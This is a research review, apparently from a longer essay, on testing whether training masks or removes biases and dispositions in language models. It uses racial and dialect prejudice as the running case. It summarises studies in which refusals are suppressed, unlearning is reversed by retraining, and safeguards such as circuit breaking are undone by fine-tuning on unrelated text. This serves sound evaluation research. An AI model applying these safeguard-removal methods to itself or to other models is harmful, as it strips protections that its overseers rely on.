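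A refusal could more obviously be a mask, since it stops the model from giving an answer that might have been biased. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put 4,800 questions to ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each time asking which of ten groups was most likely to fit a description, such as a strong job candidate or a terrorist. Several models refused most of the questions.

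After the researchers reduced refusals, the models answered nearly all the questions, and their choices were far from even. For example, when asked who was likely to reoffend, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Black" 56 per cent of the time, where an even spread over the ten groups would give 10 per cent. Himelstein and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses such biases without eliminating them.

The study shows that a refusal is not evidence of fairness. It is less clear that the answers reveal a prejudice that training had masked. The researchers didn't test the models from before safety training, so we can't tell whether the same preferences existed earlier, came from later training, or came partly from the intervention. This makes the evidence of the second grade at best. Refusals can't have hidden much in Llama 3.1 8B, because even without the intervention it gave a usable answer to 92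 per cent of the questions in at least one of several attempts.

The questions also forced the model to name one of ten groups. Its answer may reflect a guess at statistics or a stereotype associated with the question, and neither necessarily affects how it treats an applicant. The researchers included neutral descriptions, such as "a person who drinks water", which help to show how uneven a model's choices are when no stereotype is involved.

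They considered whether their intervention might itself add bias. Two runs of another method for getting answers got them about equally often but produced noticeably different biases, so that method must have added some bias of its own. To check their own intervention, they ran Llama 3.1 8B on a separate bias test with and without it, and most of the bias scores barely changed. But refusals on the test's ambiguous questions fell only from 73 to 69 per cent, so the check provides little evidence about cases where the intervention turns many refusals into answers.

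### Removing a mask or adding a disposition

Suppose a researcher changes a trained model's activations and its rate of hostile answers rises from 5 to 40 per cent, the rate before training. The intervention may have removed a mask, added hostility, or disrupted the model in a way that happens to produce hostile answers. The return to 40 per cent doesn't distinguish between these, because a researcher who can choose the strength of an intervention can often find one that gives the expected rate. Comparisons with other interventions and other models are more informative:

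| Check | If the intervention removes a mask | If it adds hostility | If it only disrupts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a random change of the same size | Little effect | Little effect | Similar hostility |
| Apply the intervention to the model from before training | Little effect | Hostility rises | Similar disruption |
| Apply it to a model that was never hostile | Little effect | Hostility rises | Similar disruption |
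| Make the intervention stronger | Hostility levels off near the old rate | Hostility may keep rising | The text becomes less coherent |
| Compare the adjectives with the original ones | Close match | Match depends on what the intervention adds | Poor match |

Random changes are the easiest control, but they only rule out the possibility that any disruption would have the same effect. A direction that represents hostility will have more effect than a random one even in a model with no prejudice, so the researcher also needs to try the intervention on the other models to find out whether it adds hostility.

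If training created the mask, an intervention that removes it should have nothing to remove when applied to the model from before training. This check is less useful if that earlier model already contained some of the mechanisms that training later used.

The check is harder to run on a model that was never hostile. Two networks trained separately can arrange their activations in completely different ways, so a direction that represents refusal in one may represent nothing in the other. The researcher can use two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, whose activations are more likely to correspond, or repeat the search for a direction in the second model.

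Strengthening the intervention can help show whether it only removes a mask. In the formula *r = d(1 − m)*, removing the mask can reduce *m* only to zero, so the observed rate *r* can't rise above *d*. If *d* is still 40 per cent, a rate of 90 per cent shows that the intervention has done more than remove the mask. However, a strong intervention may damage the model before the rate levels off.

As with role-play prompts, a close match with the original adjectives means little if the intervention supplies familiar stereotypes. A direction found by comparing hostile and friendly descriptions of Black people would probably supply them. A more convincing test would be to find the supposed block using prompts on other subjects, then check whether disabling it brings back the particular adjectives the earlier model preferred.

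### Masked good dispositions

A masked disposition can also be a good one. A generous person can be too frightened to help someone, and bad training might similarly block a model's helpfulness without removing it. Researchers could look for this in emergent misalignment, where bad training on a narrow task makes a model harmful more generally.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) compares GPT-4o models before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into combinations of a few patterns, called features, from a set of about two million. Earlier work at OpenAI had found features of malicious characters that became more active after the fine-tuning. This study instead examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most.

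Many of the features that mattered were related to answering questions and giving advice. The one whose activity fell most was especially active where the assistant's reply begins, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. When the researchers strengthened it, misaligned answers fell below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, and the answers remained coherent.

There is some evidence that bad training had masked a helpful disposition and that the researchers unmasked it. The features were active in the original model, which was helpful, and the weakened ones were still there for the researchers to strengthen. But the researchers set the strength of the intervention to a fixed fraction of the typical size of the model's activations, not to the amount needed to return the feature to its old level. Strengthening the feature could therefore have imposed helpfulness on the model instead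 of uncovering what was left of the original disposition. A better test would strengthen the feature only until it returned to its original activity.

OpenAI also did the reverse experiment, weakening the features in the original model. Many of the features that best corrected misaligned models had only a limited effect in making the original model misaligned. By contrast, the features of malicious characters could make a model either more or less misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the malicious features cause misalignment and that the helpful ones protect against it.

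Weakening many of the helpful features in the original model mostly didn't reveal a malicious disposition, as it should have if those features had been masking one. The result also suggests that the original model's good behaviour didn't depend on any one of these features, so restoring one of them may not restore whatever made the model behave well.

After the bad training, the malicious features were stronger and the helpful ones weaker. We could describe this as malice masking helpfulness, or as the loss of a protection against malice. Both descriptions fit the same change in activity. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the causes of the original good behaviour are still active and what is opposing them.

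### Disturbing a model and letting it recover

All these experiments measure what a model does during an intervention. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Marzieh Zare suggests also studying what happens afterwards. Researchers would disturb a model's internal activity for some time, stop, and then observe whether its behaviour returns to what it was. The idea is that behaviour produced by a stable disposition should return, while behaviour that depends on cues from an evaluation may settle into a different pattern.

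Zare proposes this test but reports no experiment that tries it. The design includes two controls. First, the situations used to measure recovery should not repeat the original prompt or any cue about rewards, since these could bring back the good behaviour by themselves. Second, researchers should compare the model with another that behaves the same way in ordinary evaluations for a different reason, such as an instruction rather than training. If both recover in the same way, the test has failed to distinguish them. Recovery also wouldn't show that a disposition is good, because a prejudice can be stable too.

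Recovery has no obvious meaning for an ordinary language model. Changing its activations doesn't change its weights, so a new conversation starts unaffected. Within the same conversation, the effects can last because the model continues from the text it produced during the disturbance and from stored intermediate results. Zare accepts that the idea of a system returning to a stable state is largely figurative for models without lasting memory. The test therefore suits dispositions held within a conversation, or in a system that keeps memories, better than dispositions held in the weights.

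To use this method on a supposedly masked prejudice, researchers could push a model towards hostility for several turns and see how long the hostility lasts after they stop. They would then give the same transcript to an undisturbed copy of the model. If the copy is equally hostile, the text explains the lasting effect, and if not, the stored results probably do. They would also need to run the same test on a model that was never prejudiced, because any model might take a few turns to stop playing a hostile character.

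Even a clear difference would not show whether training had removed the prejudice or only masked it. Hostility that lasts longer in the trained model might come from an old prejudice that training had masked, or from a weaker one that the disturbance had temporarily strengthened. The test measures how stable a pattern of behaviour is, so researchers would still have to compare the mechanism behind the behaviour with the one that existed before training.

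## Testing by retraining, with comparison models

Retraining can show that part of an old mechanism remains even when nobody can find it in the network. A tester trains the model a little towards the response it has lost, then checks how fast the response returns and whether it also returns in cases the retraining did not cover. If the earlier training left the mechanism mostly intact, small changes to the weights may restore the response. If the earlier training dismantled the mechanism, the model should have to relearn the response mostly from scratch.

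Fast relearning of a response is weak evidence by itself that training only masked the disposition, because language models learn many things quickly. The tester needs a comparison model that never had the response but otherwise resembles the trained model as closely as possible.

### The saving

The quantity to report is how much less retraining the trained model needs than the comparison model:

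*saving = 1 − (updates the trained model needs) / (updates the comparison model needs)*

An update is one small adjustment to the weights. Both models must receive the same retraining data and reach the same level. A saving of 0 means the trained model's past made no difference, and a saving close to 1 means the response came back almost at once.

Take the invented model whose hostile responses to prompts naming Black people fell from 40 to 5 per cent, and suppose that retraining gives these results:

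| Model | Hostile responses at the start | Updates to reach 40% | Updates to learn an unrelated association |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 5% | 20 | 45 |
| Never hostile | 2% | 50 | 50 |

The saving is 1 − 20/50, or 60 per cent, but some of it has nothing to do with hostility. The trained model also learns an unrelated association 10 per cent faster, so it may learn slightly faster in general. It also starts slightly ahead. If the comparison model takes 6 updates to climb from 2 per cent to the trained model's starting point of 5 per cent, counting only the updates after that reduces the saving to 1 − 20/44, or about 55 per cent.

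Psychologists have long used savings, the faster relearning of material learned before, to detect memories that people can no longer recall or recognise. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) applied the idea to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 576 invented facts. One version of the model learned the facts. A control version was trained on the same names and answers equally often, but never learned which answer went with which name. Both versions were then trained on about 3,000 new facts until the old ones had partly faded.

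The version that had once learned the facts relearned them faster in all three training runs. The benefit was modest, at about 18 per cent fewer updates than a never-seen fact required. A third version, which had learned wrong answers to the same questions, learned the facts no faster than the control, so practice with the questions doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

The first version still had a small lead over the control when relearning began. Zhou adjusted for this lead statistically, and the benefit remained. Harsher training almost removed the lead, but only by damaging the model so badly that both versions were guessing. Two models that start at the same level are therefore not always a fair comparison.

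This design also shows that a comparison model for prejudice should handle the words "Black" and "lazy" and the test's sentence frames as well as the trained model does. The only difference should be that it has never linked the two words. Otherwise some of the saving may come from the trained model's better handling of the words.

### Tasks with a known mechanism

In an influential early experiment, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) trained small networks to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead. The networks were simple enough that the researchers knew what computation to look for. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

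Many networks seem to have learned this shortcut. When the fine-tuning made only small adjustments at each step, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to bring back the old ability to count *a*. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. The original mechanism survives inside it, like a glass inside packing, but also keeps working, and the wrapper changes its result.

The researchers then retrained the networks to count *a*. Those that had practised counting both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates, and those that had hardly ever counted *b* took about 3,000. Networks that had started out counting *b*, and had never learned to count *a*, needed about 4,500 and learned only with larger adjustments at each step. Even the slowest recovery therefore took roughly a third fewer updates than learning to count *a* for the first time. However, with larger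 adjustments and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning could change the old computation itself.

A second experiment used language models that write simple children's stories. The models learned in pretraining to include plot twists, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to stop. Only one of three fine-tuning methods reduced twists to the 12 per cent found in a control model pretrained without them, so it gives the fairest comparison. The ranges below cover two sizes of adjustment:

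| Updates of retraining | Stories with a twist, after training against twists | Stories with a twist, control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–81% | 81% |

The first model recovered faster, though the control caught up. The published percentages may be very imprecise, because nearly all are rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each could come from as few as 16 stories. If so, 56 per cent is nine stories and 31 per cent is five. The models' ability to predict stories with twists is better evidence. The models trained against twists needed only 30 to 300 updates to reach a level that the control models never reached.

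*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies the question in small networks where researchers can see how the weights encode each logical rule. The researchers erased one rule by several methods and then retrained the networks. Training on examples of the erased rule alone easily restored it in every case. Training on examples of all the rules restored it where the erasing method had largely preserved the old encoding, but was much less effective after a method based on distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs. This supports the idea that easy recovery reflects a surviving mechanism. It also suggests that retraining can be too direct a test, because using only examples of the erased rule would have made every method seem merely to mask it.

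### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out two problems with using relearning speed as a natural check on whether it succeeded. First, without a reliable comparison, nobody knows how many updates would count as fast. Second, retraining on the missing facts teaches them again, so a correct answer afterwards may come entirely from the retraining.

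Deeb and Roger solved the second problem by randomly splitting the facts into two sets. They applied an unlearning method to both sets, retrained the model on the first and tested it only on the second. They chose facts that don't help in guessing one another. For example, nobody could work out from the dates of other events that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If a model gives the right year after retraining on other events, it can't have learned the year from the retraining, so the year must already have been in the weights and retraining made it accessible again.

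They scored the result as a ratio:

*recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining*

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for each of the three unlearning methods they tried. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because the ratio includes correct guesses. With four answers to choose from, a model that knows nothing gets 25 per cent right. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 70. Subtracting 25 from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 83 per cent. Even so, there is little doubt that the methods had mostly hidden the facts.

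As a control, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and retrained a model on some of them. The model had never seen any of these birthdays before, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest. Since this was the best of several attempts, it is close to guessing, as expected.

When the researchers first taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for two of the three methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25 per cent, so those two methods may have removed most of what the model had learned. Facts learned in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. If the same is true of prejudices, a method tested on a prejudice implanted by fine-tuning could look more thorough than it would against one learned in pretraining.

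Failure to recover the second set doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If training had masked each fact by a separate mechanism, undoing the mechanisms for the first set would leave the second set masked. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. This lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, but retraining raised it to 83. They caution that more natural examples might behave differently.

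Which unlearned facts a model recovers depends on the form of the retraining data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors and then unlearned those about ten of them. They tried to recover the ten authors' full names with two retraining sets. One asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and included their names in the questions. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test.

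Retraining on the second set consistently recovered more of the names. In one case, the first set recovered nothing even after many updates, while the second needed only a few. The test required an exact full name, which the second set did not contain, so the names must have survived in the weights. The block seems to have depended more on the form of the question than on the person it was about. A tester who retrains on the right topic but in the wrong form could therefore miss a surviving mechanism.

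### The pull back towards pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than later training, which might make it hard to override. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When the springs are pulled, the stiffer one changes length less. Similarly, they argue, further training worsens a model's fit to the small alignment dataset much faster than its fit to the huge pretraining dataset. They derive this from a theorem in which each rate of change is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. But the theorem assumes the model learned from all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another.

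In their first experiment, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096, meaning that the model predicted the target answers better. This is consistent with elasticity, but the later versions had already been trained on the data used to train the earlier ones, which may explain the lower loss.

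The second experiment comes closer to testing a disposition. Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, or to give safe answers, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, then trained them in the opposite direction with up to 2,000 examples. Models that had received more of the good training did better at first, but declined faster and ended up worse than those that had received less. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

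A higher starting point could explain why the fall is steeper, but not why it ends lower. However, a model that has seen 10,000 film reviews may learn to write negative ones faster simply because it has had more general practice with film reviews. To distinguish this effect from a pull towards pretraining, we would need a comparison model pretrained without negative reviews, which the experiments did not include. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples.

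Elasticity, if it is real, is a general tendency to return to pretraining behavior. A stretched spring is longer even though it will shorten when released. Similarly, a model's prejudice might be much weaker than before and still be easy to strengthen, so elasticity alone would not show that training had only masked the prejudice.

### Two sources of comparison models

The most direct way to get a comparison model is to leave the relevant material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, which they measured with less sensitive questions on related science. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some with documents on the subject and some without. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and the models' general abilities did not noticeably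 decline.

The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning the missing material through 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, researchers have usually been able to undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred updates. We should expect this difference if those safeguards leave the knowledge in place.

Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles gave a cleaner comparison, because such articles can't teach the missing biology. It did not improve the scores of the filtered models, which never had the knowledge. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous topics. Since the articles didn't supply the knowledge, the safeguard must have left it in the weights. Deeb and Roger used the same reasoning, and the filtered models' results confirm it here.

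Making comparison models by filtering requires pretraining a new model, which is very expensive at the scale of current products. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to risk removing too much data rather than too little, so their filtered models may lack related vocabulary as well as dangerous facts. The missing vocabulary could explain some of the models' slowness to learn. Zhou's control version was meant to solve this problem.

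The other way is distillation, which means training a fresh network on the outputs of an existing model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with two small language models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English only. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly the same on both Korean and English text. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model. Finally, they trained all three networks on Korean.

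The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the others, and the fresh network learned it at about the same rate as the English-only model. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which the missing skill was multiplication and division, showed the same pattern. Retraining can therefore reveal differences in what two models retain from earlier training, even when their outputs agree almost perfectly on the texts used to compare them.

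The fresh network also resisted relearning when its teacher was a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. In another version of the method, Lee, Foote and colleagues partly randomised the old weights before distillation instead of using a fresh network. The more they randomised the weights, the slower the relearning was, which is further evidence that something in the old weights had made relearning faster.

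A tester could use this method on a model whose training has supposedly masked a prejudice. A fresh network trained on the model's outputs would learn its fair answers without inheriting its weights. If retraining then made the original model hostile much faster than the copy, the original must contain something that the copy did not learn from its outputs. But the copy would also learn any bias that still shows in those outputs, such as a response to dialect. It is therefore a suitable comparison for overt bias that training has hidden, but not for covert bias that remains visible. The copy may also learn more slowly in general, so the tester should measure how fast both models learn something unrelated.

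### A disposition to acquire a disposition

Retraining changes the weights, which are thought to have the disposition. A critic can therefore say that the test creates a new model and measures that model's prejudice instead. A dead wire attached to an electro-fink would become live when touched, but it is dead until then. In the same way, quick relearning may show only that a model is disposed to *acquire* a prejudice. Every language model has that disposition to some extent, because enough hostile training text would make any of them hostile.

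A large saving doesn't answer this objection. A woman who spoke Portuguese as a small child and has since forgotten it might relearn it in half the time a beginner needs. She has clearly kept something, perhaps an ear for the vowels, but she can't speak Portuguese now, and there is no reason to think her ability to speak it is intact but blocked. Similarly, the formerly bilingual model may have kept its representations of Korean letters and common words but lost much of what connected them.

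One response is not to count retraining as evidence of concealment. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) says that a model conceals an ability if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without any change to the weights. If no such input works, the ability counts as erased, even if a little fine-tuning would restore it. Under this definition, the model being tested stays the same throughout. The definition also suits people who use a model but will never retrain it, because they mainly want to know what the present weights can do.

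But this rule classifies some unlearned models as having lost information that is still in their weights. It counts the unlearning method RMU as erasure, although Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy after RMU. The classification also depends on which prompts people try. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which hand-written prompts extracted supposedly unlearned information from an RMU-treated model without retraining.

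A better reply to the objection is that some information returns without being taught again. The electro-fink supplies what the dead wire lacks, but retraining on other dates couldn't have supplied the year 1948. The information that distinguishes 1948 from 1949 was in the weights before the retraining began, so at least part of the causal base was too. Similarly, if lessons on the names of animals brought back Portuguese words for kitchen utensils that nobody had mentioned, the woman who has forgotten Portuguese would have kept at least part of the causal base of her ability.

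This reply shows that a base remains, but a masking claim needs more than that. Retraining could restore a hostile response by disabling a block or by repairing a cut link between the word "Black" and the old association, and a cut link is not a mask. Untaught items would recover in much the same way in both cases. Their recovery can therefore rule out that training completely destroyed the old association, but a tester who wants to show that something blocks it still has to look inside the network.

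### From facts to biases

None of these experiments tested dialect prejudice, and the reasoning about facts doesn't automatically apply to it. Deeb and Roger needed facts that are independent of one another, but stereotypes such as "lazy" and "ignorant" tend to appear together in racist text. A model that had never been hostile might therefore learn from a few examples with "lazy" to use "ignorant" too. Emergent misalignment shows how far learning from narrow examples can spread. So if insults that weren't in the retraining examples appear, that alone doesn't show whether retraining recovered an old prejudice or taught a new one.

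A tester could look for details that a general hostility would not predict. Suppose that before training, a model associated Black people strongly with "loud" and hardly at all with "dirty", and the tester retrains it using neither word. If "loud" returns and "dirty" does not, and a comparison model given the same retraining shows no such difference, the trained model has probably kept part of its old association. With 37 adjectives, as in matched guise probing, the tester could retrain on some and compare the scores of the others with their scores before training. The test should use different sentence frames from the retraining, because otherwise the model might only learn to put insults into a particular frame.

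Biases may also be easier to acquire than facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested other researchers' language models, which had been trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

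If they are right, a small saving in updates would be poor evidence that training had removed a prejudice. A comparison model that never had the prejudice might acquire it in 6 updates, so the trained model couldn't be much faster even if its old association were intact. The tester could retrain with smaller adjustments to spread the learning over more updates, or rely more on the pattern of untaught adjectives than on speed.

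The choice of comparison model also matters more for biases, because a model can know a stereotype without being disposed to apply it. A model that has never encountered the stereotype would have to learn both what it is and how to use it, while a fair model that already knew it would only have to start using it. If the comparison model doesn't know the stereotype, the trained model may therefore need less retraining because of knowledge that any model trained on a wide range of text would have. Filtering tends to produce comparison models that lack this knowledge. Distillation may do better if its texts include discussions of racism, since the fresh network could then learn what the stereotype is from a model that no longer openly endorses it.

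## Weighing the results

Each kind of test can give a result that fits more than one explanation. A tester who wants to combine several results should therefore list the explanations not yet ruled out, and what each one predicts, before running the tests.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose training has greatly reduced a model's hostile responses to prompts that name Black people. There are at least four explanations:

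- *Masked*: a single disposition responds to both racial labels and dialect. Training left it intact, and something now blocks its effect when a prompt names the group.
- *Weakened or removed*: a single disposition responded to both, and training damaged its causal base.
- *Two dispositions*: the responses to labels and to dialect had separate causal bases, and training removed only the one for labels.
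- *Narrowed*: a single disposition responded to both, and its mechanism survives. Training cut the link from the label to the mechanism, at least in prompts like those used in training, and nothing blocks the response.

The table gives their predictions. Within a row, cells with the same letter make the same prediction, so that observation can't separate them.

| Observation after training | Masked | Weakened or removed | Two dispositions | Narrowed |
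|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert bias stays near its old level | Yes (a) | No | Yes (a) | Yes (a) |
| Hostility to the label returns when the prompt changes in a way unrelated to race | Yes, if the change lifts the block (a) | No (b) | No (b) | Yes, if the prompt is unlike those used in training (a) |
| What returns matches the original profile of adjectives | Closely (a) | Nothing returns, or the match is poor (b) | Nothing returns, or the match is poor (b) | Closely (a) |
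| Label and dialect share an internal mechanism | Yes, and something opposes the label's effect | They did, but it is damaged | No | They did, but the label no longer reaches it |
| Retraining restores hostility to the label faster than it creates it in a comparison model | Much faster (a) | Little faster (b) | Little faster (b) | Much faster (a) |
| Treating the covert bias also reduces the overt bias | Yes, but only visibly once the block is lifted (a) | Little is left to treat | No | Yes, but only where the label still reaches the mechanism (a) |

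These predictions are for clear cases. If training weakened a disposition by half, the results would be intermediate. For example, the disposition would partly return, and restoring it would take moderately less training than teaching it from scratch.

Masking and narrowing differ only in the row about internal mechanisms, so outputs alone give no good reason to prefer one to the other.

Finding a bias inside the model that its answers don't show is not enough to fill in that row. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, ask whether models that pass bias tests no longer represent the underlying associations or have only learned not to express them. To find a direction for a user's perceived expertise, they subtracted a model's average activations for sentences typical of novices from those for sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic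 in depth for years". When users stated their race or gender, the model's activations shifted along this direction, but the reading level of its answers hardly changed. The direction can affect decisions. In a hiring task with 111 CVs, pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations one way along it raised the hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8 per cent.

This shows that a model can represent a difference between groups that doesn't appear on a particular measure. It doesn't show that anything masks a prejudice, because the difference may be too small to affect the reading level. The main experiments used only instruction-trained models, so they can't show whether the difference existed before that training. The difference also doesn't always follow familiar stereotypes, since Gemma-2-9B gave high expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

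*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tests the same change to the weights on models from before and after instruction training. The change reduced bias in base versions of Llama and Mistral, and it also worked well when the researchers then applied it to the instruction-trained versions. They conclude that pretraining fixes biases so deeply that ordinary fine-tuning can't modify them. A more cautious conclusion is that whatever the change acts on survived instruction training. Alternatively, the change might add a block of its own, which could suppress bias in either version regardless of where the bias came from.

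### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine observations. We start with a probability for each hypothesis *H*. After an observation *E*, we multiply each probability by the likelihood, which is how probable *E* would be if that hypothesis were true. Then we divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

*P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / Σ_j P(H_j) · P(E | H_j)*

The example below leaves out narrowing for now and gives the other three hypotheses equal odds. The likelihoods are invented, because nobody has measured how often masked, removed or separate dispositions produce these results.

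| Step | Masked | Weakened or removed | Two dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of persisting covert bias | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after observing it | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood of a profile-matched return of overt bias | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability after observing both | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Covert bias persisted after training, which is strong evidence against removal. If training had damaged a single disposition behind both overt and covert bias, the model's response to dialect should also have weakened. The result does not help distinguish masking from the possibility that overt and covert bias come from two separate dispositions, because covert bias would likely persist in either case.

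The second observation does distinguish masking from two dispositions. If overt bias returns with its original adjectives after a prompt change unrelated to race, masking becomes 3.5 times (0.7/0.2) as probable as two dispositions. The likelihood under two dispositions is above zero because the new prompt might supply a well-known stereotype that happens to match the old one.

### How the answer moves

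The final probabilities depend on the invented numbers, so a tester should vary them:

| Change to the example | Masked | Weakened or removed | Two dispositions | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.22 | left out |
| A matched return has likelihood 0.5 under two dispositions | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.41 | left out |
| Persisting covert bias has likelihood 0.4 under removal | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 | left out |
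| Two dispositions starts at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | left out |
| The overt bias does not return | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | left out |
| Narrowing joins at equal odds, with likelihoods 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The likelihood of 0.5 would suit a tester who had not tried the new prompt on an unbiased model, and so couldn't rule out that the prompt itself introduced the stereotype. If the likelihood were 0.7, the stereotype's return would no longer favour masking over two dispositions.

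If the test for covert bias picks up something besides prejudice, it may be more likely to keep showing bias even after training has removed the prejudice. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, for example, the difficulty of predicting African American English (AAE) may have distorted the adjective scores.

Different starting probabilities can be reasonable too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between people's implicit and explicit biases is consistently weak. This is some reason to give two dispositions the higher starting probability, but a weak one, because noisy measures also lower correlations and a language model may not be organised like a person.

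Adding narrowing as a possible explanation affects the case for masking most. It lowers the probability of masking from 0.77 to 0.46 without any new evidence, because the original example left out the closest alternative to masking. A high probability for masking therefore means little unless the calculation includes narrowing.

When observations are related, each new likelihood should be the probability of that result given the hypothesis *and* the earlier results. Suppose the overt bias returns when the prompt asks for a table, and again when it asks for a bulleted list. The second result adds little evidence if the list works for the same reason as the table. Treating the two results as independent would then overstate the probability of masking, which would rise to 0.92 in the original example.

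The same problem arises when reading the literature. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that increasing model size and training with human feedback reduce explicit bias but do little about implicit bias. The 2024 research it cites for this appears to be the dialect study, so anyone who counted both would be counting the same result twice.

### Treating one bias and measuring the other

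Researchers can test whether overt and covert bias share a causal base by treating one and measuring the other. If training reduces overt bias but covert bias persists, the result is consistent with masking, with narrowing, and with two separate dispositions. Treating covert bias and measuring overt bias is more informative, because masking and two separate dispositions would then predict different results.

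Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, ran the less informative version. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on preference data about harmlessness and measured explicit and implicit bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly stable.

Their implicit measure is hard to interpret for race. The model chooses one name from a mixed list to go with a good word and another to go with a bad word. With five names from each group, random choices would give the stereotyped pairing 28 per cent of the time (5/10 × 5/9). A model that always chose one name from each group, but matched them to the words at random, would give it 50 per cent of the time. The six large models that Zhao and colleagues also tested scored between 27 and 46 per cent on race, which doesn't clearly show a stereotype.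 A small model's score could stay stable partly because the model keeps guessing. The large models' scores for gender and occupation, from 73 to 100 per cent, are much stronger evidence of bias.

Sun and colleagues provide evidence in the more informative direction. They reduced Llama 3 8B's implicit bias by fine-tuning it to treat "black" and "white" as races. This also reduced its explicit bias, from 61.1 per cent to 11.5 when they changed only the early layers and to 0.5 when they changed all of them. The model with all layers changed failed to give an explicit answer in 16.8 per cent of responses, which may account for some of its improvement. The early-layer model failed to give one in only 3.7 per cent, too few to explain a fall of about 50 points.

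This result seems to favour a single disposition, but it could also arise if each bias had its own causal basis. Sun and colleagues think their fine-tuning helps the model recognise race and then suppress the bias, rather than removing the association. If so, it could reduce both biases by making the model suppress each one more often.

A treatment can also make a model less biased in general. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that treating three small models for gender and race bias also shifted their scores for religion, nationality and physical appearance. The paper suggests that the biases are probably correlated inside the models. The treatment may instead have pushed the models away from stereotypes indiscriminately. The overall score of one model, TinyBERT, fell from 58.16 to 46.22, past the ideal value of 50. A test of transfer therefore needs a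 control bias with no obvious connection to the treated one.

The best model to test first is the one from before training, because its overt bias is still visible. Before training, the invented model gave hostile answers to 40 per cent of prompts that name Black people and 68 per cent of texts in AAE. After training, the first rate is only 5 per cent, which leaves little room for a further fall. Suppose researchers fine-tune the earlier model on pairs of AAE and SAE texts until the rate for AAE texts falls to 17 per cent, a quarter of what it was. If the treatment weakened a shared mechanism, the rate for prompts that name Black people might fall to about 10 per cent, while a control such as bias against older people should barely change. If the rate for those prompts stays at 40 per cent, that favours two separate dispositions.

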